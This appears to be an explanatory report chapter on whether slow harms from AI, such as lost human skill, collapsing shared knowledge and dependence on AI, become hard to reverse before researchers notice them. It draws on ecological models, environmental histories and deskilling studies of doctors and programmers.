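Increasing returns make a choice hard to reverse because other people have made it too. A physical or social system can also resist reversal because of hysteresis, which means that its state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. Restoring the old conditions therefore doesn't necessarily restore the old state.

An imaginary lake holds 80 units of phosphorus, a nutrient that feeds algae. Each year 8 units flow in and a tenth of the phosphorus washes out, so the total stays at 80. If the total rises above 100, the sediment on the lake bed starts to release another 6 units a year. The water doesn't look murky until the total reaches 130.

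> next year's stock = 0.9 × this year's stock + inflow + release from sediment

With an inflow of 8, the lake is stable at either 80 units without the release or 140 units with it. Now suppose farms expand and the inflow rises to 11.

| Years after the inflow rises | Stock | Water | What would restore the lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.5 | Clear | Returning the inflow to 8 |
| 11 | 100.6 | Clear | One year with an inflow of 3, then 8 |
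| 17 | 133 | Murky | Fourteen years with an inflow of 3, then 8 |

The lake crosses its threshold in year 11 but doesn't look different until year 17. If the farmers then go back to their old practices, the stock rises to 140 and the water stays murky. They have to keep the inflow far below its original level for over a decade before that level is safe again.

The lake was in danger well before year 11, since it can't stay clear indefinitely with any inflow above 10. But restoring the old inflow during the first ten years would have saved it. Large ecosystems can also respond slowly after conditions pass a dangerous level, which gives people time to restore the earlier conditions. The difficulty is political, because someone has to persuade the farmers to give up income while the water is still clear.

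Ecologists call this kind of lasting switch a regime shift. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Insight #2 Regime shifts* (2016), a single large shock can cause one, but more often a gradual change weakens the processes that keep a system in its current state. This weakening usually goes unnoticed until the shift happens.

An agency can have a similar threshold if its experienced staff train its new staff. Suppose training a new intake takes 20 experienced caseworkers. If 25 remain, the agency can rebuild its workforce by hiring at the old rate, but if only five remain, the same hiring budget will no longer be enough. The lake is only an analogy, because biologists can measure phosphorus, but nobody has measured such a threshold for most institutions. Many of them may decline and recover smoothly.

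### Skills that fade when AI does the work

In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) applied this kind of reasoning to dependence on AI. They modelled it by assuming that people need some skill to learn more, learn only by practising, and forget what they don't use.

The model tracks human skill, H, which ranges from 0 to 1, and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, D. The AI's ability is K, where 1 is the level of a human expert.

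> rate of change of H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD
>
> rate of change of D = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

In the skill equation, α is the speed of learning and β is the speed of forgetting. Learning slows as D rises, because people practise only on the tasks they keep. The term ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill begin again through teaching. In the delegation equation, γ sets how fast people hand over more work when the AI is better than they are (K greater than H), and δ sets how fast they do so when others are doing the same.

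Delegation therefore lowers skill, which widens the gap between people and the AI and leads to more delegation. While K is below 1, the equations have two stable states, one with full skill and no delegation and the other with no skill and full delegation. People's starting point determines which state they reach. When K reaches 1, only the state with no skill and full delegation remains stable.

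Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people whose skills and habits varied at random, with the AI unavailable 5% of the time. The random variation pushed people into dependence sooner than the equations alone would. Average skill stayed above 0.80 while K was below 0.80, then fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and 0.05 at K = 0.95. Park and colleagues call the steepest point of the fall, at about K = 0.85, the critical threshold K*. A modest improvement in the AI, from K = 0.85 to K = 0.90, removed almost three quarters of the remaining skill. The paper's title refers to a result in ecology, in which a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey.

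The simulation also suggests that very reliable AI makes people more vulnerable. With K at 0.90, average skill ended at 0.127 when the AI never failed. It ended at 0.346 when the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, because each failure forced people to practise. But these figures measure only remaining skill, and outages that frequent do damage of their own, so planned practice makes more sense than unplanned failure. In the simulation, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raised final skill from 0.159 to 0.305. Requiring 40% raised it to 0.528, which is still a loss of nearly half of full skill.

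The claim of irreversibility is weaker than it looks. Park and colleagues give a recovery time of 77.8 time units in one place, give about 2,000 in another, and write of centuries elsewhere. With the AI removed and their learning rate of 0.05, their skill equation gives about 92 units to go from no skill to half of full skill. That would be less than two years if a unit is a week, or almost eight if it is a month. The figure of 2,000 seems to ignore that learning speeds up as skill returns.

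In these equations, dependence lasts mainly because people with little skill start delegating to the AI again as soon as they can. If K is below 1, a long enough period without AI could lead them to prefer their own work. If K is 1 or more, they would drift back to dependence whenever that period ended.

The evidence for a sudden collapse is weak. Park and colleagues fitted the forgetting rate to four studies of measured skill loss, using one measurement from each, so the fits can't distinguish a sudden collapse from a gradual decline. They also fitted the model to average mathematics scores across rich countries from 2003 to 2022, where it did only slightly better than a smooth curve with no threshold. The data tracked the spread of the internet and smartphones, not delegation to AI. They call K* a "model-derived hypothesis".

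Estimates of K for real systems call for similar caution. Park and colleagues estimated K by dividing AI scores on four tests of knowledge, coding, medicine and law by expert human scores. Their estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in March 2023, was 0.86, already past the threshold. They treat these figures as upper bounds because passing a medical exam, for example, is only a small part of a doctor's job.

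People might also use the time that AI saves to become better at something else. When Park and colleagues added a second skill, this shift helped as long as the AI was good at only one of the two, but both skills collapsed once the AI was good at both. By their account, calculators did so little harm because they are narrower than AI, replacing arithmetic and leaving most other skills in use.

### Knowledge that nobody replaces

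A society can also lose knowledge while each person in it makes better decisions. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this possibility in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. In the model, knowledge of the case is worthless without general knowledge.

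A doctor who works hard on a diagnosis learns about the patient and also adds a little to medical knowledge. The doctor benefits from the diagnosis but gets almost nothing for that contribution. If an AI system offers good advice about the patient, the doctor sensibly puts in less effort. The patient may be better off, but the doctor adds less to medical knowledge.

The stock of general knowledge, X, changes from one generation to the next as follows:

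> 1 ÷ next X = 1 ÷ (X + E) + Σ²

E is what the present generation adds through its effort. Σ² measures how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. Suppose X is 4, E is 4 and Σ² is 1/8. The right-hand side is 1/8 + 1/8, or 1/4, so X stays at 4. If AI halves E to 2, X falls to about 3.4 in the next generation and, if E stays at 2, eventually settles at about 3.1.

But E changes in the model, because effort is less rewarding when there is less general knowledge to combine it with. As people try less, knowledge falls further, which reduces effort again. If effort responds strongly enough, there can be two stable outcomes, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. More accurate AI widens the range of starting points from which general knowledge collapses to none. Beyond a certain accuracy, the outcome with plenty of general knowledge no longer exists.

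In the basic model, the equations near zero knowledge imply that total collapse can be stable only if effort is very sensitive to reward, with a 1% fall in the reward for effort cutting effort by more than 4%. If effort is less sensitive, knowledge could still fall a great deal, but some would remain.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, call how much people's effort responds to AI the pivotal unknown, because Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate it. Professional standards or curiosity might keep people working things out. If people used the time they saved to solve harder problems and share the answers, the model's central mechanism would fail. Kallel and El Louadi cite a fall of about a quarter in questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. This fits the model, but programmers may have moved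 the same reasoning into private chats and company wikis.

Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the generations in the model are identical and never overlap. A profession whose older members keep teaching for decades would have more protection than the model allows for.

The assumption that AI adds no general knowledge is also doubtful, because AI already helps scientists design new proteins. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension of their model. They find similar results as long as AI-generated data can't fully replace human effort, but knowledge no longer falls to zero.

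Recovery in this model resembles restoring the lake. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, policymakers would first have to suspend the AI until general knowledge had risen back above the tipping point, and then permanently cap the AI's accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi consider this remedy politically infeasible, and few governments would win support for making a useful product worse. Better ways of pooling and sharing human knowledge look more promising, since in the model they always leave people better off and make collapse less likely.

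### Would people pay to switch?

Some economists doubt that harmful lock-in happens often. The standard example of such lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which Christopher Sholes arranged in 1873 to stop an early typewriter's bars from jamming. According to Arthur, employers bought QWERTY typewriters, typists learned the layout and teachers taught it, so the rival Dvorak keyboard of 1932, reportedly 35% faster, never caught on. The online guide *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* also presents QWERTY and the VHS video format as inferior technologies that won.

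Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged the keyboard story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that much of the evidence for the Dvorak keyboard came from its inventor, August Dvorak, or from poorly controlled tests. In a US government test in 1956, ten typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the Dvorak keyboard. With further training, they improved more slowly than typists who had stayed with QWERTY.

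They argue more broadly that people will pay to switch if the gain is large enough. A company with hundreds of typists could have retrained them and kept the profit, and the owner of a better technology can offer it cheaply to the first users. Arthur rules out such discounts in his model by assuming that nobody owns either technology. Large switches do happen. Jedlička notes that American railways once had more than twenty incompatible gauges before a single standard replaced them.

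This is a good reason to distrust stories in which everyone knows of a better option and nobody takes it, but it is a weaker reason to doubt slow AI harms. In later work, Liebowitz and Margolis separated choices that people regret only in hindsight from choices that they could have known were wrong at the time. They count only the second kind as a market failure, and they think it is rare. The benefits agency's choice was of the first kind, because nobody knew about the wrongful refusals in year 1. Earlier research could have helped by supplying that knowledge. The claimants, who bore the harm, also could not have paid the agency to switch.

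A decision not to switch can be sensible even though a real loss has already occurred. Suppose ending the wrongful refusals is worth £60 million, keeping the caseworkers would have cost £10 million, and rebuilding the workforce later costs £80 million. On these figures, the agency is right not to rebuild, but late discovery has cost society £50 million.

### Would people resist?

All these models also leave out organised resistance. Jedlička makes the same criticism of the gradual scenarios and attributes the omission to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts. Jedlička's examples of resistance include the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s.

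Jedlička mainly proposes separating the "technological singularity", a threshold in the development of AI, from a "social singularity", a break in social life that people cause because they expect the technological threshold to arrive. Their fears and hopes might change laws, provoke conflict or halt AI development before AI reaches any such threshold. If so, people could respond to a danger in advance, and the timing condition would be easier to meet.

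However, people who anticipate harms in this way are likely to focus on dramatic dangers. Jedlička's present-day examples include hunger strikes against advanced AI and a screenwriters' strike over its use. Someone who fears superintelligence or losing their job has no particular reason to check a sample of refused benefit claims.

Even in Jedlička's account, some risks become apparent only once they are deeply entrenched, as happened with fossil fuels and climate change. Jedlička also warns against assuming that societies will escape the next trap because they escaped earlier ones. People whose jobs depend on AI may form a bloc to defend it, and a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. Jedlička does not estimate how likely any of this is, but argues that more outcomes are possible than the gradual scenarios allow, and that lock-in remains one of them.

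These objections leave a more modest claim than the collapse of all skill or knowledge. Going back can get harder for years while decision-makers see only benefits. This doesn't require an exact threshold or a passive public, only that the means of going back wear away faster than evidence of the harm builds up.

Jedlička's most useful point for slow harms may be that countries will adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. If one country keeps its caseworkers, other countries can compare their refusal rates with its own, and its staff could help train new caseworkers elsewhere. That protection would disappear if every country dismissed its caseworkers in the same few years.

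## When do researchers notice slow harms, and how quickly do they respond?

The timing condition starts from the date of salience, so it matters how long slow harms usually take to attract researchers. The environmental harms of the last century took anywhere from a year or two to more than half a century.

### Why slow change draws little notice

People judge whether something is unusual by comparing it with what they are used to, which changes over time. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how fast this happens with the weather. They collected 2.18 billion tweets posted by people in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted those about the weather for each county and week. They then compared each week's temperature with the 1981–1990 average for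 the same place and time of year. Because some counties had warmed or cooled since then and others had hardly changed, the researchers could test whether people still commented on unusual temperatures after living with them for years.

In cold weather, people tweeted more about the weather when the temperature was below the historical average. But this increase disappeared where temperatures had been that low for more than five years in a row. Unusual heat stopped attracting comment even sooner, though the estimates for heat were less precise. The results suggest that people judge what is normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to years two to four.

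Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather. It was still worse in extreme temperatures after five to ten years of exposure, so the weather was still bothering people.

A moving baseline can hide most of a steady trend. Suppose an agency's rate of wrongful refusals starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point a year, and people compare each year with the one five years before:

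> apparent rise = yearly increase × age of the baseline = 1 × 5 = 5 points

The rate is 15% after 10 years and 35% after 30 years, but it seems 5 points too high both times. Moore and colleagues got a similar result when they applied their estimate to 40 runs of a climate model with high emissions. The United States became much hotter over this century relative to a fixed baseline, but temperatures stayed only slightly above normal relative to the moving baseline, and on average 26% of years seemed cooler than expected.

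The figure of two to eight years comes from tweets about the weather and may not apply to research on AI. Climate change also attracted a large research effort despite this effect, because scientists had long temperature records and didn't need to rely on memory. But expertise alone doesn't prevent the effect. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly pointed out in *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995) that each generation of fisheries scientists took the stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, and so underestimated the long decline. Shifting baselines probably do the most damage where nobody has kept records. If the benefits agency never asked caseworkers to decide a sample of claims twice, it has no old error rate to compare with the new one.

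Slow harms also lack an event that newspapers can report or legislatures can investigate. Moore and colleagues cite earlier work showing that policy tends to advance during "windows of opportunity", which depend partly on public attention. An accident or a leaked document can open such a window on a particular day. When a workforce shrinks by a tenth each year, legislators have no particular reason to hold a hearing this month rather than next year.

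A harm may also be too small in each victim for any of them to notice. Suppose a pollutant lowers a population's average IQ from 100 to 95. No parent could tell that a child had lost five points. But if the spread of scores stays the same, with a standard deviation of 15, the share of people below 70 roughly doubles, from 2.3% to 4.8%. This would be noticed only if someone decided to compare large groups.

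### Three environmental warnings

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (two volumes, 2001 and 2013) collects histories of harms that governments were slow to control. The table compares three of these harms. The dates are approximate, because people can disagree about what counts as a warning, a sizeable effort or an effective remedy.

| Harm | First warning | Sizeable research effort | Effective remedy | Warning to remedy |
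|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the ozone layer | 1974 | Mid-1970s | 1987: international treaty | 13 years |
| Lead in petrol, United States | 1925 | 1970s | 1996: ban for road vehicles | 71 years |
| Asbestos, Britain | 1898 | 1960s | 1999: ban | 101 years |

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Other scientists could take up the question at once, partly by luck, because the US government was already paying for research on the stratosphere over worries about supersonic airliners. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later, and rich countries had almost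 entirely stopped making CFCs by 1996.

The phase-out of CFCs came too late to prevent the ozone hole but early enough for the ozone layer to recover, which scientists expect to happen over Antarctica by about 2066. The problem was easier to fix than most slow AI harms are likely to be, because a few large companies made most of the CFCs and could sell substitutes, instruments could measure the ozone loss, and the public could see images of the hole.

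The response took much longer for lead, which US companies began adding to petrol in the 1920s to make engines run smoothly. After several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning, the Surgeon General called a conference in 1925, where doctors warned against spreading lead through city streets. A committee then examined about 250 drivers and garage workers over a few months, found no grounds for a ban and recommended further study. For the next four decades, Robert Kehoe did most of that research, and his laboratory depended on money from the lead and petrol industries.

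Kehoe maintained that some lead in the body was natural, partly because he had found it in Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic. The geochemist Clair Patterson had run into lead contamination while measuring the age of the Earth. In 1965 he argued that experts had mistaken typical lead levels for natural ones, and that modern Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as people had before industry. Research on lead in children grew in the 1970s, and US regulators cut the lead content of petrol in stages before the 1996 ban.

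British factory inspectors gave the first official warning about asbestos in 1898. A government study in 1930 found lung disease in many long-serving asbestos workers, and Britain began to regulate dust in part of the industry the next year. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that can take decades to appear. Britain took almost 40 years after that to ban asbestos, so a shortage of research explains only part of the delay. The European Environment Agency cites a Dutch estimate that the Netherlands would have had about 34,000 fewer victims and €19 billion less in costs if it had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993.

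A harm may be remedied late even if it was never locked in. Refiners could stop adding lead to gasoline within a few years once regulators insisted, and the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. Children who had already lost some intelligence did not regain it, but the practice was reversible all along. Asbestos is closer to lock-in because builders put it in the walls and ceilings of millions of buildings, where removing it is expensive and can be dangerous.

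These cases can't show how often attention comes too late, because the agency looked for cases where the warnings were right and the responses slow. It had little reason to include harms that people caught early and fixed quietly, or warnings that proved wrong. In the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had presented as regulation of harmless things, and judged only four to be false alarms. Their finding is a good reason to distrust the critics' lists, but it doesn't show that false alarms are rare, since many warnings fade before anyone regulates anything.

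Lists of past harms leave out those that nobody has noticed, so the historical record makes deferral look better than it should. The cases still show that delays of many decades can happen in rich countries with good scientific institutions, even when doctors already know that the substance is a poison.

### How quickly researchers change subject

Once a problem is known, researchers still have to leave other work to study it. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 25 million scientific papers and a large set of US patents, and found that researchers who move far from their previous subjects usually have less impact. To measure how far a researcher had moved, they compared the journals each paper cited with those its author had cited over the previous three years, on a scale from 0 (the same mix of journals) to 1 (no overlap).

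Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest pivots. This penalty for pivoting appeared in almost every field and had grown over five decades.

In 2020, scientists from many fields turned to COVID-19, which showed that researchers can change subject within months when a problem dominates the news and the funding. Papers about the disease attracted many citations, but authors who had moved far from their earlier work to write them still did worse than those who had moved less. A scientist who takes up a slow harm before it gets much attention faces the same penalty for changing subject, without the citations that COVID-19 papers attracted.

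Citations are an imperfect measure of useful work. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version praised the data but wanted more attention to the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain part of the result. Timing could matter a great deal, since a paper that opens up a neglected subject may go uncited for years. But even if the penalty reflects slow recognition and not weaker work, it will discourage a young scientist who needs a permanent job in three years from pivoting.

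The number of people who study slow AI harms is hard to establish but clearly small. The 80,000 Hours careers guide *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and that only tens work on each of many other risks. Organisations devoted to AI safety had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About five of the 2025 staff worked at the Alignment of Complex Systems group, which led the work on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and two worked at a group that studies lock-in.

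Such counts leave out many academics, including people who study automation, the loss of skills or public administration without calling it AI safety. The economists who modelled knowledge collapse, for example, would not appear in them. So the number of people doing relevant work is larger, perhaps much larger, though most of them are not asking when a harm will become hard to reverse.

Small fields usually take years to grow. The number of technical staff at AI safety organisations rose by about 21% a year between 2010 and 2025. At that rate, a field of 30 people would take about 16 years to reach 600. If it doubled every year, it would take a little over four. A field can grow faster when outsiders join. In one collection of papers, which a language model sorted by topic, the number of AI safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 954 in 2026, and only 150 of the 2026 papers were linked to a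 known safety organisation or funder. Headcount will matter less if AI does much of the research.

Research on gradual disempowerment has not yet grown in that way. 80,000 Hours labels its profile of the problem "exploratory" and lists four organisations where people might do relevant research, one of them a grant-maker. It recommends more research to clarify the problem and says it is unclear which interventions would be best.

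### Why AI safety researchers turn away

Even among people who already worry about AI, many don't take up the subject. Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, offered an explanation in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (February 2025), after a year and a half of conversations about the scenario. Kulveit found that people often moved the problem elsewhere instead of addressing it. When asked why an economy would keep serving people whose work it no longer needed, they said the state would take care of it. When asked why the state would do so, they pointed to another part of society under the same pressure. Kulveit compared this to a shell game, in which a swindler keeps moving a pea from one cup to another.

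Kulveit also described a "flinch", in which someone starts to think about the problem and then turns to an easier one. Others left the whole problem to future AI.

Kulveit thought local incentives made this worse. An AI company can assign a team to make its model follow instructions, and a funder can judge after a year or two whether the team is making progress. Neither can as easily assign a team to keep governments dependent on their citizens. A company that sells replacements for human workers also has little commercial reason to pay for research into what happens when everyone buys them.

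This is one participant's observation, and an author who hasn't convinced listeners can easily mistake their disagreement for avoidance. A commenter suggested a less psychological explanation, that researchers knowingly prefer threats that seem more real and easier to start work on. The commenter asked for detailed scenarios, such as how a state might look in five years, so that sceptics could point to the step they rejected.

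Either vagueness or incentives would explain the shortage of researchers. If vagueness is the main obstacle, one convincing worked example or a good measure of human influence could quickly attract more. If incentives are the main obstacle, better arguments will achieve little until somebody else pays for the work.

Researchers may also leave a slow harm unstudied because they are confident that future AI or later researchers will solve it. One person may reasonably make that choice. But if everyone in the field does the same, those later researchers will have no colleagues to learn from and no earlier results to build on.

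### Has the subject already become salient?

In October 2026, CBS News brought gradual disempowerment to a national audience in the United States with *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. The article reported that researchers thought the time to prepare was now, and that one of them called it "a civilization-scale problem". Most readers had probably not heard of the scenario before. The reporter's post depends on funding from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that supports coverage of AI, so the article is weak evidence that newsrooms in general have become interested.

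The technology site Futurism covered the story the next day. Its article, *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (Landymore, 2026), focused more on individuals who let AI do their thinking, such as students and hikers stranded on a mountain after an AI planned their route. Jay Chooi, whose company evaluates the role of robots in the workplace, had told CBS News that gradual disempowerment was at the top of his list, and that many people felt powerless because a solution would need "a whole-of-society approach". Because a stranded hiker is more newsworthy than a government that depends slightly less on its taxpayers each year, press coverage may draw researchers to personal dependence on AI well before the loss of political influence.

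Worry about AI in general is much more common. In an AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of US adults said development was too fast and only 8% said it was too slow. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in each. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

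These results make it hard to argue that the public is indifferent. But someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be thinking of jobs, fake videos, or extinction. The answers don't show how many people have considered whether an office could still do its work without AI.

General worry can still help with a particular harm before the evidence on it is complete, as it did with leaded petrol. In 1970 Americans were alarmed about smog, and Congress passed a strict Clean Air Act. Carmakers met its limits on exhaust gases by fitting catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so from 1974 US petrol stations had to offer unleaded petrol. The best-known study of low-level lead exposure and children's intelligence appeared five years later.

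Something similar could happen with AI. If fear of runaway AI led to a law requiring public agencies to keep enough staff to work without it, the law would also protect the caseworkers' skills. But the benefit to children in the 1970s depended on a coincidence, because lead damaged the device that cleaned exhaust gases. Fear for human survival could just as easily produce pre-release safety tests for new models, which would not detect wrongful refusals at a benefits office. It could also send most new money to sudden threats, which already have far more researchers.

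Evidence as of late 2026 suggests that awareness of gradual disempowerment has spread faster than research on it. A news report and a few small research groups amount to far less attention than the deferral argument depends on, but they are a better start than lead had in the 1930s. If the number of researchers grows quickly over the next few years, late attention will be less of a worry for this scenario than for smaller harms that are never named or reported in the news.

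### Harms that nobody has named

A defender of deferral can object to any example of an unnoticed harm by pointing out that the person giving it has noticed the harm. If researchers can already describe gradual disempowerment, for instance, the defender might say that attention has come early and there is nothing to fix.

The objection gives some reason to doubt any confident prediction that a harm people are already discussing will take everyone by surprise. It is also a reason to be wary of hypothetical cases such as the benefits agency, because the writer knows from the start what the officials will miss.

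But a harm can be named long before many people study it. British inspectors identified the danger of asbestos dust about 60 years before a large research effort began. People can also know about a kind of harm without knowing where it is happening. Doctors had known since antiquity that lead was poisonous, but in 1930 they didn't know how much of it city children were absorbing, or what small amounts did to them. Similarly, an official at the benefits agency could have guessed in year 1 that an AI system might refuse valid claims, without knowing that this one was doing it on a large scale.

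It is even possible to estimate how many harms remain unfound without being able to name them. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Two teams could search for harms from the same office's use of AI, without consulting each other, and apply the same formula:

> estimated total = (first team's findings × second team's findings) ÷ findings in common

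If one team finds 12 harms, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6, or 20. The teams have found 16 between them, which leaves about 4 that neither has found.

The formula assumes that all harms are equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. The first assumption is probably false for slow harms. If both teams find the dramatic failures and miss the gradual ones, their lists will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low. For example, if both teams find the same ten harms, the formula gives a total of ten, even if they missed many others.

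## Is dependence on AI systems already hard to reverse?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, predicts an "irreversible entanglement" of society with AI. In this scenario, companies adopt AI because their competitors do, and the work then becomes so fast and complicated that they need more AI to keep up. Eventually, markets and essential infrastructure "cannot be disentangled from AI without risking collapse", and people no longer have the skills to take over. The paper compares this to the power grid, which nobody could shut off without causing immense harm.

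The claim that dependence on AI systems will be hard to reverse is a forecast offered without data, though the evidence as of late 2026 supports parts of it. People who rely on AI often perform worse when they work without it soon afterwards, but nobody has shown that the loss lasts. Switching AI suppliers may be getting easier, but hardly anyone has tested whether a large organisation could stop using AI altogether.

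Depending on a particular AI model is different from depending on AI in general. A country can close any one power station if the others produce enough electricity, but it can't do without electricity. Similarly, a company might be able to drop any one AI model and still be unable to work without AI.

Dependence can be technical, organisational or personal. It is technical when a company's software, or its suppliers', needs a particular AI system that engineers would have to replace. It is organisational when the staff and procedures for doing the work another way are gone. It is personal when individuals have lost a skill or never learned it. By year 7 the benefits agency had all three kinds of dependence, and a new software contract would have solved only the technical one.

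### Doctors who work with AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the large bowel that could turn into cancer. Some hospitals use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor who gets used to the marks might search less carefully without them.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied whether doctors at four Polish centres became worse at colonoscopy without AI after they started using it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using AI for some patients. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical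 reasoning.

Something other than lost skill may explain the fall, because nobody randomly assigned patients to the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier. The mix of patients could also have changed. If doctors tended to use the AI on patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, they would have found fewer in the other patients even if their skills had not declined.

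A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp, or growth, at least 5 mm across. The table compares only work done without AI, so it leaves out the period when the doctors used it.

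| | Poland, experienced | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Examinations before AI | 795 | 1,075 | 678 |
| Later examinations without AI | 648 | 1,045 | 476 |
| AI use at the time of the later examinations | Still in use for other patients | Ended | Ended |
| Growths found before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Growths found later | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
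| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no change, and a lower ratio means doctors found growths less often. The ratio for the inexperienced Norwegian doctors is close to 1, despite the higher raw percentage, because the calculation adjusts for differences between patients, who were older in the last phase.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors excludes a fall as steep as the central Polish estimate, but not a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The studies also counted different kinds of growths. And since the Polish doctors were still using AI and the Norwegians had stopped, Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI.

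The Norwegian trial can't show that the doctors regained a lost skill, because Pedersen and colleagues did not test them without AI during the phase in which they used it. Their skill may have dipped and recovered, or it may never have changed. The experienced doctors may also have paid the AI little attention, since they found no more polyps with it than without it, and some disliked the sound it made.

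Another weakness of the trial is that three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase, too few to say much about them. Beginners also improve with time, which could hide a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline after AI came into use.

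The doctors in both countries had used AI for far less than the ten years in the benefits agency example. A study that could settle the question would test the same doctors without AI before, during and after several years of use, and count how many examinations they needed to regain their old detection rate. Formal models of skill loss can't replace such a study because they have to assume how quickly people relearn.

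### Programmers who are still learning

Beginners who rely on AI may never acquire the skills that experienced doctors risk losing. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 mostly junior software engineers in an experiment for Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools. All of them knew the programming language Python, but none knew Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once.

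The engineers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could produce the complete, correct code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on how the library works, how to read its code and find errors in it. The engineers who had used AI averaged 50%, against 67% for the others, and the gap was widest on finding errors. The AI group finished the programs about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

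Speed and scores seemed to depend on how participants used the AI. Four who handed over the whole task were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%, almost as much as the group without AI. Four who kept asking the AI to fix or check their code were the slowest, at 31 minutes, and scored 24%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the AI, so the better learners may simply have been more curious.

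Participants took the quiz minutes after the task, and Anthropic concedes that the experiment did not settle whether quiz scores predict long-term skill. An engineer who learned little about Trio in half an hour could presumably learn it the following week. The experiment therefore shows how a skill gap can start, but it did not test whether the gap closes once someone practises without help.

Evidence from longer periods is weaker. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes an experiment with 55 students. After 48 hours, 41% of those who had used AI couldn't recall a single line of their program, compared with 4% of those who had worked without it. But forgetting a line that the AI wrote doesn't mean a student can't program. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) is a study of logic puzzles in which participants asked for help more often when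 they had to give up less to get it, and those who asked for help did worse once it was gone.

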